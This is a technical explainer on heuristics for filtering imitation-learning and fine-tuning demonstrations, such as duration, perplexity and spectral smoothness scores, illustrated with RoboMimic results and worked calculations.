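# Cheap heuristics for demonstrator quality in imitation and fine-tuning data

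## What a quality filter does to demonstration data

Imitation learning builds a robot controller or a language model from recorded examples of behaviour. A person steers a robot arm through a task, or writes out the answer to a question, and a model trains on the recording until its output resembles it. Each recording is a demonstration, and whoever produced it is the demonstrator. The demonstrator can be a robot operator, an annotator, a forum author, or another model acting as teacher. The method is popular largely because it needs no formula for success and no trial and error, but the model also learns whatever the demonstrators did badly.

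Large collections of demonstrations come from people of uneven ability, and nobody has time to watch or read them all. Builders therefore sort by signals that are easy to obtain, such as the time a demonstration took, the length of an answer, the seniority of the annotator, the votes a post received, or how predictable a text is to a language model. Each signal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality the builder cares about. Removing the demonstrations that score badly on a proxy raises the dataset's average quality but also has side effects, most of which follow from fairly simple mathematics.

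### The two training losses

In robotics the standard technique is behaviour cloning, meaning supervised learning of actions from the observations in demonstrations. At each moment the robot is in some state $s$ (camera images, joint positions) and the demonstrator takes an action $a$. The model, which roboticists call a policy and write $\pi_\theta$, has to predict $a$ from $s$; $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, give the usual loss over a dataset $D$:

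$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Training lowers this number by making the recorded actions more probable. Many robot systems instead minimise the squared distance between predicted and recorded actions. The two methods are equivalent if the policy's output is a bell curve of fixed width centred on its prediction.

The equivalent for language models is supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model to reproduce chosen answers. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the loss for a prompt $x$ and an answer of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) as

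$$L(\theta) = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_1\mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_2\mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_T\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})\big]$$

where $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the answer's tokens, each predicted from the prompt and the tokens before it. Builders usually mask the prompt, so that only the answer's tokens count. This is behaviour cloning with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action.

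Neither loss has a term for whether the task went well. If an operator hovers over the mug for two seconds before picking it up, the model is trained to hover for those two seconds too. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model minimizes the loss by copying its demonstrator exactly, including the hesitations, or by reproducing a blend of demonstrators if the data comes from six of them. Keeping only successful demonstrations only partly solves this. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) worked with robot datasets in which every demonstration completed its task, and still found some whose removal improved the trained policy.

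### Surprisal and perplexity

Several of the cheap proxies for text come from a language model's own probabilities. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, use the standard definition of a token's surprisal, its negative log-probability given the tokens before it:

$$\text{surprisal}(t_k) = -\log p_\theta(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

A predictable token has low surprisal, and the surprisals of an answer's tokens sum to the fine-tuning loss above. If an answer has low surprisal under the model about to train on it, the loss on that answer is already low. The model should learn such an answer easily, and may have little left to learn from it.

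Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average surprisal per token. Averaging corrects for length, because long texts are less probable than short ones whatever their content. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* gives an example with a three-word language and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on this text, as if it were choosing among three equally likely words each time. A second model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. The text then has probability $0.8^4 \times 0.1 = 0.041$, and the perplexity falls to 1.89. Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, so the results of a perplexity filter depend on which model does the scoring.

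### Three things called quality

People who talk about high-quality demonstrations can mean the demonstrator's skill, which belongs to a person and shows up over many recordings. They can mean the merit of a single demonstration: whether this answer is correct, whether this movement is smooth. Or they can mean training value, which is how much an example improves the model trained on it. Write $J(D)$ for the average performance of a policy trained on the dataset $D$. The training value of a demonstration $\xi$ is then

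$$J(D) - J(D\setminus\{\xi\})$$

that is, performance with it minus performance without it.

Computing this exactly would take one retraining per demonstration. Agia and colleagues approximate it with an influence function, which estimates how performance would change if training gave $\xi$ slightly more weight:

$$-\nabla_\theta J^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi)$$

Here $\ell(\xi)$ is the loss on the demonstration, and its negative gradient is the direction in which the demonstration moves the parameters. The matrix $H$, the curvature of the training loss, is used to convert that direction into an actual shift. The gradient of $J$ measures whether the shift raises or lowers success. The estimate requires a trained policy and a batch of test runs, 100 in simulation and 25 on the real robot. People use proxies because measuring something like a demonstration's duration takes much less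 work.

The three meanings are correlated to some extent, but the exceptions are large. On RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark whose demonstrations carry human quality labels, Agia and colleagues compared their influence-based method with DemInf, a filter that favours diverse but predictable demonstrations. DemInf kept the better-labelled data, but policies trained on the influence-based selection did as well or better.

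A second experiment had a real robot tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place and one third picked it up first. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding became unreliable. A policy trained on all the data always slid, and always failed. Scores based on quality rated the pick-up demonstrations lower because they varied more, and policies trained on the data those scores kept went on sliding. Selection by influence brought success to between 84% and 88%. (One of the two quality-based scores, DemInf, uses the demonstrations alone, so nothing about the altered bin could enter into it. The other was an even mix of influence and a quality measure, computed from the same test runs as the influence method, and it failed as well.)

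Wrong solutions can be as useful as right ones for training a language model. Kopiczko and colleagues took maths solutions written by one model, split them by whether the final answer was right, and trained another model on each set for the same number of updates. After sixteen passes through the data, the model trained on wrong answers scored 29.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 23.4% for the model trained on right ones. On two years of the AIME mathematics competition, the scores were 40.0% against 37.3% and 33.3% against 34.2%, which is close to a draw with only thirty problems a year. The researchers tentatively suggest that the wrong answers came from harder problems. If so, a correctness filter would have removed the difficult material, and difficulty is a hidden quality, meaning a property that adds training value but that the proxy ignores or penalises.

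The training value of data also depends on the learner. Yang and colleagues trained five student models on solutions from each of eleven teachers. DeepSeek-R1's solutions ranked second for LLaMA-3.1-8B but seventh for Qwen-2.5-3B. In 2023, Belkhale and colleagues had formally defined dataset quality for robots as a function of the demonstrator, the amount of data and the learning algorithm, so the same recordings can differ in quality from one learner to another.

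### Filtering, weighting and conditioning

Practitioners commonly use a demonstration's score in three ways. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats all three as ways to get some of the benefits of reinforcement learning from ordinary supervised learning.

Filtering drops the low scorers. Weighting keeps everything but changes each example's share of the loss, so that training minimises

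$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

with a larger weight $w_i$ for a better score. Filtering is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. Conditioning leaves the loss alone and shows the score to the model as an extra input. The model learns what good and bad behaviour each look like under their labels, and at test time the builder supplies the label for good.

*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scores for filtering, weighting and conditioning. Its models are vision-language-action (VLA) policies, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The score measures progress towards the goal over a window of ten frames. Filtering keeps the top half of the recorded time steps. Weighting increases a time step's weight exponentially with its progress, up to a cap of 2. Conditioning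 sorts the data into five equal bins and adds a tag from 1 to 5 to the instruction, with the tag set to 5 at test time.

Only filtering removes rejected data from training entirely. Very uneven weights can have nearly the same effect, because an example with a hundredth of the usual weight has almost no effect on training.

### What happens when demonstrations disagree

The best theoretical argument for filtering starts from squared error. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, use it to justify filtering robot data by smoothness of movement. Fix a state $s$ and let $\mu(s)$ be the average action that demonstrators take there. For any recorded action $a$,

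$$\|\pi(s)-a\|^2 = \|\pi(s)-\mu(s)\|^2 + 2\langle \pi(s)-\mu(s),\ \mu(s)-a\rangle + \|\mu(s)-a\|^2$$

Now average over the actions recorded at that state. The first factor in the middle term does not depend on $a$, and the second averages to zero because $\mu(s)$ is the mean. So the middle term vanishes. Averaging over states leaves

$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\|\pi(s)-\mu(s)\|^2}_{\text{policy error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Var}[a\mid s]}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

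Imitation loss has two parts. The first is the policy's distance from the demonstrators, which training can reduce. The second is how much the recorded actions differ in the same situation, which no policy can reduce. The log loss used in fine-tuning splits in a similar way, into the model's distance from the demonstrators and the demonstrators' own unpredictability. If two annotators answer the same prompt in different styles, the loss can't fall below a certain level, however long training goes on.

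Suppose half the operators steer around an obstacle on the left (action −1) and half on the right (action +1). The disagreement term is 1, and the policy with the lowest squared error outputs 0 and drives straight into the obstacle, which no operator did. Policies that can represent several separate options are less prone to this problem.

If a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is clean, with variance $\sigma_c^2$, and the rest is noisy, with variance $\sigma_n^2$, and both groups have the same average action, the disagreement term is

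$$\bar\sigma^2 = \alpha\,\sigma_c^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_n^2$$

Dropping the noisy group lowers the variance of the actions to $\sigma_c^2$, the variance within the remaining group. If the groups also differ in their average actions, the gap between those averages adds to the variance of the combined data, and dropping one group removes that too.

Low disagreement does not guarantee good data, however. Belkhale and colleagues measured action variance for three groups of human operators on a task of fitting a square nut onto a peg. The variance was 0.061 for the operators labelled worst and 0.062 for those labelled best, yet policies trained on their data succeeded 2% and 36% of the time, respectively. The researchers noticed that the worst group grasped the nut in several different places, and suspect that measuring variance one time step at a time misses this inconsistency. Filtering out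 high-variance data can also remove good demonstrations, because the variance term doesn't distinguish clumsiness from a second good strategy. In the recycling-bin experiment, the variable demonstrations were the useful ones.

### The price of removing data

A filter that keeps $k$ of $N$ demonstrations also leaves fewer examples to learn from. Kulkarni and colleagues write the resulting error as approximately

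$$\mathcal{E}(k) \approx \bar\sigma^2(k) + \frac{C\,d}{kT}$$

where $T$ is the number of time steps per demonstration, $d$ the complexity of the policy and $C$ a constant. As the filter gets stricter the first term falls and the second rises, so there can be a best size somewhere in between.

This formula probably overstates the benefit of filtering. It counts the whole disagreement term as error, although the recordings would disagree just as much if the policy output the average action perfectly. How accurately the policy can estimate that average should matter more, and noisy recordings contain some information about it. In a simple case, the policy estimates one action at one state from 100 recordings, all centred on the right action. Fifty are clean, with variance 1, and 50 are noisy. The table gives the variance of the estimate, so lower is better.

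| Variance of the noisy half | Average of all 100 | Clean 50 only | All 100, weighted by reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.013 |

Filtering out the noisy half helps only if it has more than three times the variance of the clean half. Weighting each recording by the inverse of its variance beats both filtering and equal weighting in every row. That result requires known variances and a shared average, and real datasets provide neither. If the noisy operators are also systematically wrong, keeping their recordings adds a bias that more data won't remove. Still, being noisier than the rest is not enough reason to delete a recording.

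Neither calculation includes coverage, the range of situations, tasks and styles in a dataset. Kulkarni and colleagues state that lower disagreement helps on the situations that remain in the data, and that a filter can lose this benefit by removing situations the robot will meet. This is a particular worry in robotics, where small errors add up and carry the robot into states its demonstrators never visited. But more variety is not always better. In Belkhale and colleagues' measurements, diversity of states did not track success, and variety from erratic actions often hurt.

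How much data a filter should remove seems to depend on the task. Agia and colleagues found that about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance on RoboMimic's lifting task, but that removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse on the square-nut task.

### A worked example with skill and care

The remaining problem is that a filter can improve the average and still take out something valuable. Suppose each demonstration has two properties, skill $S$ and care $C$, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and independent of each other. Its value is $V = S + C$. Skilled people work faster, while careful people take a little longer, so the time taken (measured from the average) is

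$$T = -S + 0.5\,C + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is independent normal noise with variance 0.25. The builder sees only $T$ and keeps the fastest half.

The variance of $T$ is $1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5$, so its standard deviation is 1.225. The lower half of a normal distribution has a mean 0.798 standard deviations below the centre, so the average time of the kept demonstrations is −0.977. To find what happens to the other quantities, multiply this by each one's covariance with $T$ divided by the variance of $T$:

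- Skill: $(-1/1.5)\times(-0.977) \approx +0.65$
- Care: $(0.5/1.5)\times(-0.977) \approx -0.33$
- Value, their sum: about $+0.33$

Someone who graded a sample from each half would find the fast half better on average, so the filter would seem to work. But the fast half is also less careful, and the filter removes a larger share of the most careful demonstrations. Those with care more than one standard deviation above the mean make up 16% of the original data but only 8% of the half that remains, which means the filter removes about three quarters of them.

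A stricter filter looks better but reduces care further. Keeping the fastest tenth raises mean value by 0.72 and lowers mean care by the same amount. The gain in value depends on how much care counts. If value were $S + wC$, keeping the fastest half would change mean value by about $0.65 - 0.33w$, which is negative once care matters more than about twice as much as skill. A builder who has not thought of care as a separate quality has no way of knowing $w$, even from the average grade.

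### Fair tests for a filter

Grading the data that survives the filter is therefore a weak test. Training models and comparing them is a stronger test, but it needs some controls.

One control for testing a filter is a random selection of equal size, since a smaller dataset can change a model whatever it contains. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) had published selection methods each pick 10,000 fine-tuning examples from large, varied instruction collections and compared the results with five random draws. No method consistently beat random selection by more than 1%, and a few did worse than the worst random draw. *Chasing Random* (2024) found that methods that beat random selection in one setup can lose to it when the dataset, budget or benchmark changes, and that choosing the data often takes more compute than fine-tuning on all of it.

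Later results show that selection can beat random choice in some settings. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) also found that many methods did worse than random choice on pools of millions of examples, but RDS, which compares examples by a model's internal representations of them, did better even with compute held equal. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) tested selection for a particular task, with budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples, and found that random choice often does worse at small budgets but becomes competitive on some tasks as the budget grows.

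When a filtered set is compared with a random sample of equal size, the unit of size has to be specified. The fastest half of a set of robot demonstrations contains less than half of the recorded time steps, and the longest tenth of a set of answers contains far more than a tenth of the tokens. A random sample matched only by the number of examples would therefore tend to contain more material than the filtered set in the first case and less in the second.

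The second control is training on the full dataset. If the filtered half beats a random half, the score carries information, but training on all the data might still work as well or better.

The third is an equal number of training steps. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 51,200 updates, either once through 51,200 examples or sixteen times through a random 3,200 of them. The single pass scored 17.7% on the 2024 AIME problems, and the repeated small set scored 42.3%. Much of the gap seems to come from outputs that never finish. After a single pass, only 24% of outputs reached an end, compared with 89% after 32 passes over a smaller set. The experiment used no quality filter, but a builder who had filtered the data down to 3,200 examples, matched the number of updates and seen the score more than double could easily have credited the filter. So the full dataset and the random subset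 both need the same number of steps as the filtered set.

Yan and colleagues compared filtering with random selection for their robot policies, matching the number of retained time steps and training updates. One version of their progress score treats reaching for an object and handling it as separate phases. Filtering whole demonstrations by this score beat random selection by 5.75 percentage points on the X-VLA policy and by 1.08 points on SmolVLA. SmolVLA succeeds only about 5% of the time with the full data, and a one-point difference over 1,200 trials could easily be chance. Another version of the score mostly tracks the object's progress. Filtering short segments by that version beat random selection by 3.17 points on SmolVLA but did 3.00 points worse than random selection on X-VLA.

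## Demonstration time in a robot dataset from six operators

Duration is the easiest fact to get about a robot demonstration, because the recording already contains it. Skilled operators tend to be quick, so an obvious filter to try is keeping the fast demonstrations and dropping the slow ones. A 2021 dataset lets us check this idea because its creators also graded the people who operated the robot.

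### Six operators and three grades

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, built the RoboMimic benchmark partly to study learning from people of uneven ability. For its Multi-Human data, six operators steered simulated robot arms with their smartphones while watching video in a web browser. Two were experienced (graded "better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). Each operator gave 50 successful demonstrations per task, for a total of 300 per task. Each demonstration takes its operator's grade, so a clumsy one from an experienced operator still counts as "better".

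In the Lift task, the arm picks up a cube. In Can, it moves a drink can from one bin to another, and in Square, it fits a square nut onto a peg. Transport, a harder task, needs two arms, so the operators worked in pairs. The table gives the average number of time steps per demonstration, with the standard deviation. Each second has 20 steps, so the best operators took about seven seconds on Can and the worst took about fifteen.

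| Operators | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 72 ± 24 | 143 ± 29 | 185 ± 46 |
| Okay | 94 ± 30 | 181 ± 47 | 265 ± 78 |
| Worse | 145 ± 40 | 304 ± 148 | 357 ± 150 |

Mandlekar and colleagues remark that length is "a proxy for the quality of the dataset", since less proficient people took longer. Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, measured how good a proxy it is. For a random pair of demonstrations, one by a "better" operator and one by a "worse" operator, the better operator's is shorter 95.7% of the time on Can and 93.6% on Square. The percentage of such pairs that a score orders correctly is its ranking accuracy, which would be 50% for random guessing.

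Demonstration time also affects how much each operator influences training, because behaviour cloning averages its loss over time steps, not over demonstrations. The two worst operators made a third of the Can demonstrations but supplied 48% of the time steps, while the two best supplied 23%. Training on the unfiltered data therefore gives the slowest operators the most weight, and part of any benefit from a time filter may come from reducing this. A builder could also correct the imbalance without deleting any data, by giving every demonstration the same total weight.

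### Training with and without the slow operators

Mandlekar and colleagues trained policies on data from different combinations of operators. The table shows success rates in percent for plain behaviour cloning, which bases each action on the current state alone, and for a recurrent version, which also uses the last few moments. Each number is an average over three training runs, all with the same number of updates.

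| Training data | Demonstrations | Can, plain | Can, recurrent | Square, plain | Square, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse only | 100 | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Better only | 100 | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Worse and better | 200 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Okay and better | 200 | 90.7 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| Everyone | 300 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 52.7 | 78.0 |

The grades clearly carry information. A hundred demonstrations from the best operators always gave a better policy than a hundred from the worst.

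Whether dropping the worst operators helps depends on the learner. For plain behaviour cloning, dropping them raised success on Square from 52.7% to 56.7% and on Can from 86.0% to 90.7%. These gains are about as large as the spread between training runs. For the recurrent policy, dropping them lowered success on Square from 78.0% to 74.0%, and keeping only the two best operators lowered it to 66.0%.

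*Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations* (Sojib and Begum, 2024) attributes the recurrent policy's gain from poor demonstrations to the wider range of states that inefficient operators visit. Memory may also help the policy tell fast operators from slow ones by their last few movements, which would reduce the disagreement between demonstrators described in the previous section.

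### A cut-off at 200 steps

Suppose a builder has the Can data but not the grades, and keeps every demonstration of at most 200 steps (ten seconds). If the times within each grade follow a normal distribution, the share that survives depends on how many standard deviations the cut-off lies from the mean:

- Better: $(200-143)/29 = 1.97$, so about 98% survive.
- Okay: $(200-181)/47 = 0.40$, so about 66% survive.
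- Worse: $(200-304)/148 = -0.70$, so about 24% survive.

The filter keeps about 187 of the 300 demonstrations. The best operators' share rises from a third to 52%, and the worst operators' share falls to 13%. The filter also removes about 34 of the 100 demonstrations by the adequate operators.

The real distributions are skewed, with a long tail of slow attempts. According to Bassi, the shortest Can demonstration has 98 steps and the longest 1,050. A normal curve wrongly puts 8% of the worst operators' demonstrations below 98 steps, including 2% below zero. A log-normal curve, which is also skewed towards slow attempts, gives survival rates of 96%, 70% and 25%, so the choice of curve hardly changes the result. But both curves overstate the overlap between the best and worst operators, giving ranking accuracies of 86% and 91% against the measured 95.7%. The real cut-off may well separate the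 grades a little better than this calculation suggests.

Mandlekar and colleagues chose their subsets by operator, so their results don't directly test a cut-off on time. Going by the table, a cut-off would probably help plain behaviour cloning a little. The recurrent policy trained on all the data already succeeds every time on Can, so a cut-off there could only reduce the amount of training data needed.

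### Where time and path length go wrong

The 200-step rule is meaningful only for Can. The worst operators need 145 steps for Lift, and the best pairs need 461 for Transport, so a single limit on a mixed dataset would mostly select demonstrations of easy tasks. Within a task, a limit also favors easy starting positions when others are awkward, though to a lesser extent.

Path length, the total distance the gripper travels, is the usual alternative to demonstration time. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) point out in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* that path length changes with the object's starting position and the distance to the goal, even when people perform equally well. Demonstration time includes pauses, which path length ignores, but it cannot distinguish hesitation from a deliberately slow approach to a fragile object. Sojib and Begum also noticed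 that some of their participants let the recording run after they had finished, so not all recorded time is part of the task.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a report on large-scale data collection, warns that latency in the collection system can cause wobbles and small corrections. RoboMimic's operators were between tens and several thousand miles from the simulation server, so their internet connections may explain some of the difference between them.

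Demonstration time is least reliable when the data contains failures, because their length depends on when the recording stops. RoboMimic has a diagnostic set in which one experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions. In one, the operator puts the can in the right bin, and in the other, tosses it out of the robot's reach. Bassi found that the successes are usually longer, so keeping the fastest half of the demonstrations would keep mostly failures. Ranking shorter demonstrations higher places a success above a failure only 19% of the time, and ranking shorter paths higher does so 3% of the time.

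Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, describes the opposite case. A simulated arm had to carry a bowl to a plate, and in the bad demonstrations it dropped the bowl. Successful demonstrations stopped after about 325 steps, while the bad ones ran to the 500-step limit. Path length separated the two groups perfectly. When Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, the accuracy of path length fell to 50%, and that of a smoothness score fell from 97.9% to 44.7%. For five of the seven scores in the study, much of the apparent accuracy came from the length of the recording.

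So a time filter needs a separate check for success, and any cleverer score needs a comparison with a plain stopwatch.

### Spectral power on RoboMimic and Layman2

Most of the more sophisticated scores measure smoothness, on the theory that skilled people make a few confident movements. Some of the interest in smoothness comes from *Consistency Matters* (2025) by Sakr and colleagues. Kulkarni and colleagues report that its smoothness-based consistency measures predicted 70–89% of task success rates. Sojib and colleagues name path length and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as the indicators that correlated with success, and note that the tasks were fairly simple.

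Sojib and colleagues propose spectral power instead. They use a Fourier transform to split the gripper's position over time into slow and fast oscillations, add up the power at all frequencies, and keep the demonstrations with the lowest total. Ranking a dataset this way takes about ten seconds, compared with about five hours for DemInf and six for CUPID, the influence method of Agia and colleagues.

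They tested all three on RoboMimic and on Layman2, a dataset with the same tasks and grades but with 300 demonstrations per task from 15 non-experts. These demonstrations are longer and full of trial and error. Such data can be harmful. In earlier work with lay users, Sojib and Begum replaced 20% of the demonstrations in expert datasets with clumsy but successful ones. The success rate fell from 57% to 25% on Square, and from 100% to zero on a real robot that had to pick up a spoon.

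In the 2026 comparison, each filter removed half the data. All policies were diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise and can represent several alternative movements. Some received exact object positions ("state") and others received camera images. The "Grade" column shows the results of choosing which half to keep by human grade.

| Input | Dataset and task | All data | Grade | DemInf | CUPID | Spectral power |
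|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | RoboMimic Can | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| State | RoboMimic Square | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| State | Layman2 Can | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| State | Layman2 Square | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Images | RoboMimic Can | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Images | RoboMimic Square | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
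| Images | Layman2 Can | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Images | Layman2 Square | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| | Average | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Filtering helped a great deal on Layman2 and much less on RoboMimic, where the unfiltered policies were already good. On RoboMimic's Square task with state input, filtering by the human grades scored 0.85, against 0.87 without filtering. With image input, filtering by the human grades did slightly better than no filtering, and filtering by spectral power did slightly worse. All of these differences on Square are within the spread between training runs. CUPID did worse than no filtering on average, which is hard to reconcile with Agia and colleagues' own experiments.

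One row shows how coarse the grades are. If "better" counts as 3, "okay" as 2 and "worse" as 1, the best possible half of the data averages 2.67. The half that spectral power chose on Layman2's Can task also averages 2.67. Both halves must therefore contain practically all the "better" demonstrations and none of the "worse" ones, so they can differ only in which "okay" demonstrations they include. Yet the state-based policies trained on them succeeded 71% and 86% of the time. Either "okay" demonstrations differ greatly in training value, or results vary more between runs than three runs can show.

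The comparison lacks a policy trained on a random half of the data. This matters most on RoboMimic, where any half might have done as well. For path length and jerk, Sojib and colleagues report only how well each measure preserved the average grade. Both did so less well than spectral power, and inconsistently across tasks. The alternatives did not include demonstration time.

They also tried the score in a retirement facility, where five older adults, four aged 79 to 86 and one who gave no age, taught a real robot arm to open a microwave. Each practiced for half an hour, then gave 15 to 20 demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a pretrained general-purpose robot policy, separately on each person's data, once on all of it and once on the 60% of demonstrations with the lowest spectral power. Over 20 trials per person, average success rose from 0.15 with all the data to 0.38 with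 the lowest-power demonstrations, compared with 0.27 for DemInf.

All five people's policies improved, though the fifth person's success rate rose only from 0.10 to 0.15, compared with 0.35 for DemInf. With 100 trials in each condition, a rise from 15 successes to 38 is too large to be due to chance in the trials alone, but the gap between spectral power and DemInf could be due to chance. Again, there was no comparison with a random 60% of the data.

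### Does spectral power measure time?

Sojib and colleagues say that their score emphasises the rate and consistency of adjustments "rather than absolute trajectory length". This can be checked from the formula. Let $x(t)$ be the gripper's position at step $t$ of $T$, and $X_d(k)$ the Fourier transform of its $d$-th coordinate at frequency number $k$. The score is

$$W = \sum_{d=1}^{3}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} |X_d(k)|^2, \qquad X_d(k) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_d(t)\,e^{-2\pi i k t/T}$$

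Parseval's theorem states that the total power over all frequencies equals $T$ times the sum of the squared signal. So

$$W = T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|x(t)\|^2 = T^2 \times (\text{average squared distance from the origin})$$

If an operator performs the same movement at half the speed, $T$ doubles and the average squared distance stays the same, so $W$ becomes four times as large even though the movement is just as smooth. On Can, the average "worse" demonstration is 2.13 times as long as the average "better" one, and this difference in length alone multiplies the score by 4.5.

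Smoothness, by contrast, has almost no effect on $W$. Suppose the gripper stays about half a metre from the origin, so that the average squared distance is 0.25 square metres. A constant one-centimetre wobble along one axis adds 0.00005 square metres to this average, which raises $W$ by 0.02%. Making the demonstration 1% longer raises $W$ by 2%. Shuffling the recorded positions into random order would make the gripper jump around the workspace but leave $W$ unchanged. This is because $W$ adds up the power at all frequencies, which discards the information about how much was at high frequencies, where power indicates jitter.

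Normalising the score could change this, but the printed formula neither divides by the duration nor subtracts the average position. (The paper defines power only up to a constant of proportionality, so the code may contain a division.) Dividing by $T$ would leave a score that still doubles when the duration doubles. Dividing by $T^2$ would remove the duration and leave only the average squared distance from the origin, which depends mainly on where the objects are. Subtracting the average position would turn the squared distance into the variance of the position, so wobbles would count for somewhat more, but the score would still contain the factor of $T^2$.

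If the experiments used the formula as printed, the good results on Layman2 and in the retirement facility probably came from selecting by demonstration time, which is fairly encouraging for that heuristic. Researchers could settle this without new data by ranking the same demonstrations by number of steps and training on the shortest half.

### Spectral arc length and duration

Kulkarni and colleagues use a different spectral score, which comes from rehabilitation medicine. Spectral arc length starts from the gripper's speed, computes its spectrum and measures the length of the curve that the spectrum draws:

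$$\text{SAL} = -\sum_{k=1}^{T/2}\sqrt{\Delta f_k^2+\Delta L_k^2}$$

Here $\Delta f_k$ is the step in frequency between neighbouring points of the spectrum, and $\Delta L_k$ is the change in the log amplitude of the speed signal over that step. A single confident stroke should give a spectrum that falls smoothly, and so a short curve, while many small corrections should make the curve jagged and therefore longer.

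This sum has $T/2$ terms, so a longer recording has more of them. Real spectra are noisy, and each extra point adds another jump to the arc. If the spectrum were perfectly smooth, the extra points would lie on the same curve and wouldn't affect the length. In pure noise, the logarithms of neighbouring amplitudes differ by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on average, so the arc grows by about 0.35 per time step. For the average "better", "okay" and "worse" demonstration on Can, this gives lengths of 50, 63 and 105. Bassi measured 45, 58 and 100, which is close to what noise of the same duration would produce.

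Bassi's other checks gave consistent results. On Can, spectral arc length has a correlation of 0.97 with duration and a ranking accuracy of 95.2%, almost the same as the accuracy of duration itself. Dividing spectral arc length by the number of steps lowers its accuracy to 58.2%. Bassi also limited the comparison to demonstrations of similar duration (140 to 175 steps on Can and 200 to 240 on Square) and found the following ranking accuracies.

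| Score | Can, all | Can, similar duration | Square, all | Square, similar duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 95.7% | 48.5% | 93.6% | 40.7% |
| Spectral arc length | 95.2% | 62.8% | 89.8% | 48.0% |
| Path length | 78.3% | 42.9% | 93.1% | 88.7% |
| Jerk | 58.4% | 89.6% | 43.1% | 89.6% |

Jerk, the crude measure that the newer scores were meant to replace, does best when duration is equal. It probably does poorly otherwise because moving slowly lowers every acceleration, which makes slow operators look smooth. These comparisons include only 7 demonstrations by the worst operators on Can and 13 on Square, so the steady trend as Bassi narrowed the range of durations is better evidence than any single number.

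### Envelope distance and hovering robots

The other score from Kulkarni and colleagues, trajectory-envelope distance, mostly avoids this problem. It cuts a demonstration at every moment when the gripper opens or closes, fits a smooth curve to each piece and averages the gap between the recorded movement and the curve. The cuts keep the sudden changes of a normal grasp from counting as clumsiness. On Can, Bassi found that the score had a correlation of only 0.14 with duration, but it also ranked demonstrations with an accuracy of only 55.8%.

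Kulkarni and colleagues got their best results on a block-pushing task with a real robot arm, using 200 demonstrations and 25 trials per policy. Training on the smoothest 100 demonstrations gave 88% success when smoothness was measured by envelope distance and 84% when it was measured by spectral arc length. Random sets of 100 averaged 59%, and all 200 gave 68%. In a pick-and-place task with 80 demonstrations, the smoothest 40 by envelope distance only matched the full set at 76%, while random subsets averaged 55%.

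The RoboMimic results are more mixed. On Transport, the 50 best of 300 demonstrations by spectral arc length gave 55% success, against 39% for the full set. On Square, the 50 best by either score nearly matched all 300 (75% and 72% against 76%). On a tool-hanging task, the half of the data chosen by spectral arc length gave 71%, the half chosen by envelope distance gave 58%, and the full set gave 63%. Demonstrations by people with the same grade can also differ greatly in training value. Among the 100 Square demonstrations by the two best operators, the better half by envelope distance gave 82% and the worse half gave 47%.

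Kulkarni and colleagues assume that someone has already removed the failed demonstrations. Bassi tested what happens when failures remain, using 3,900 machine-generated Can demonstrations, of which 18.4% succeed. All of them last exactly 150 steps, so duration cannot influence any score. A behaviour-cloning policy trained on the half with the lowest envelope distance succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for one trained on a random half and 89% for one trained only on the successes.

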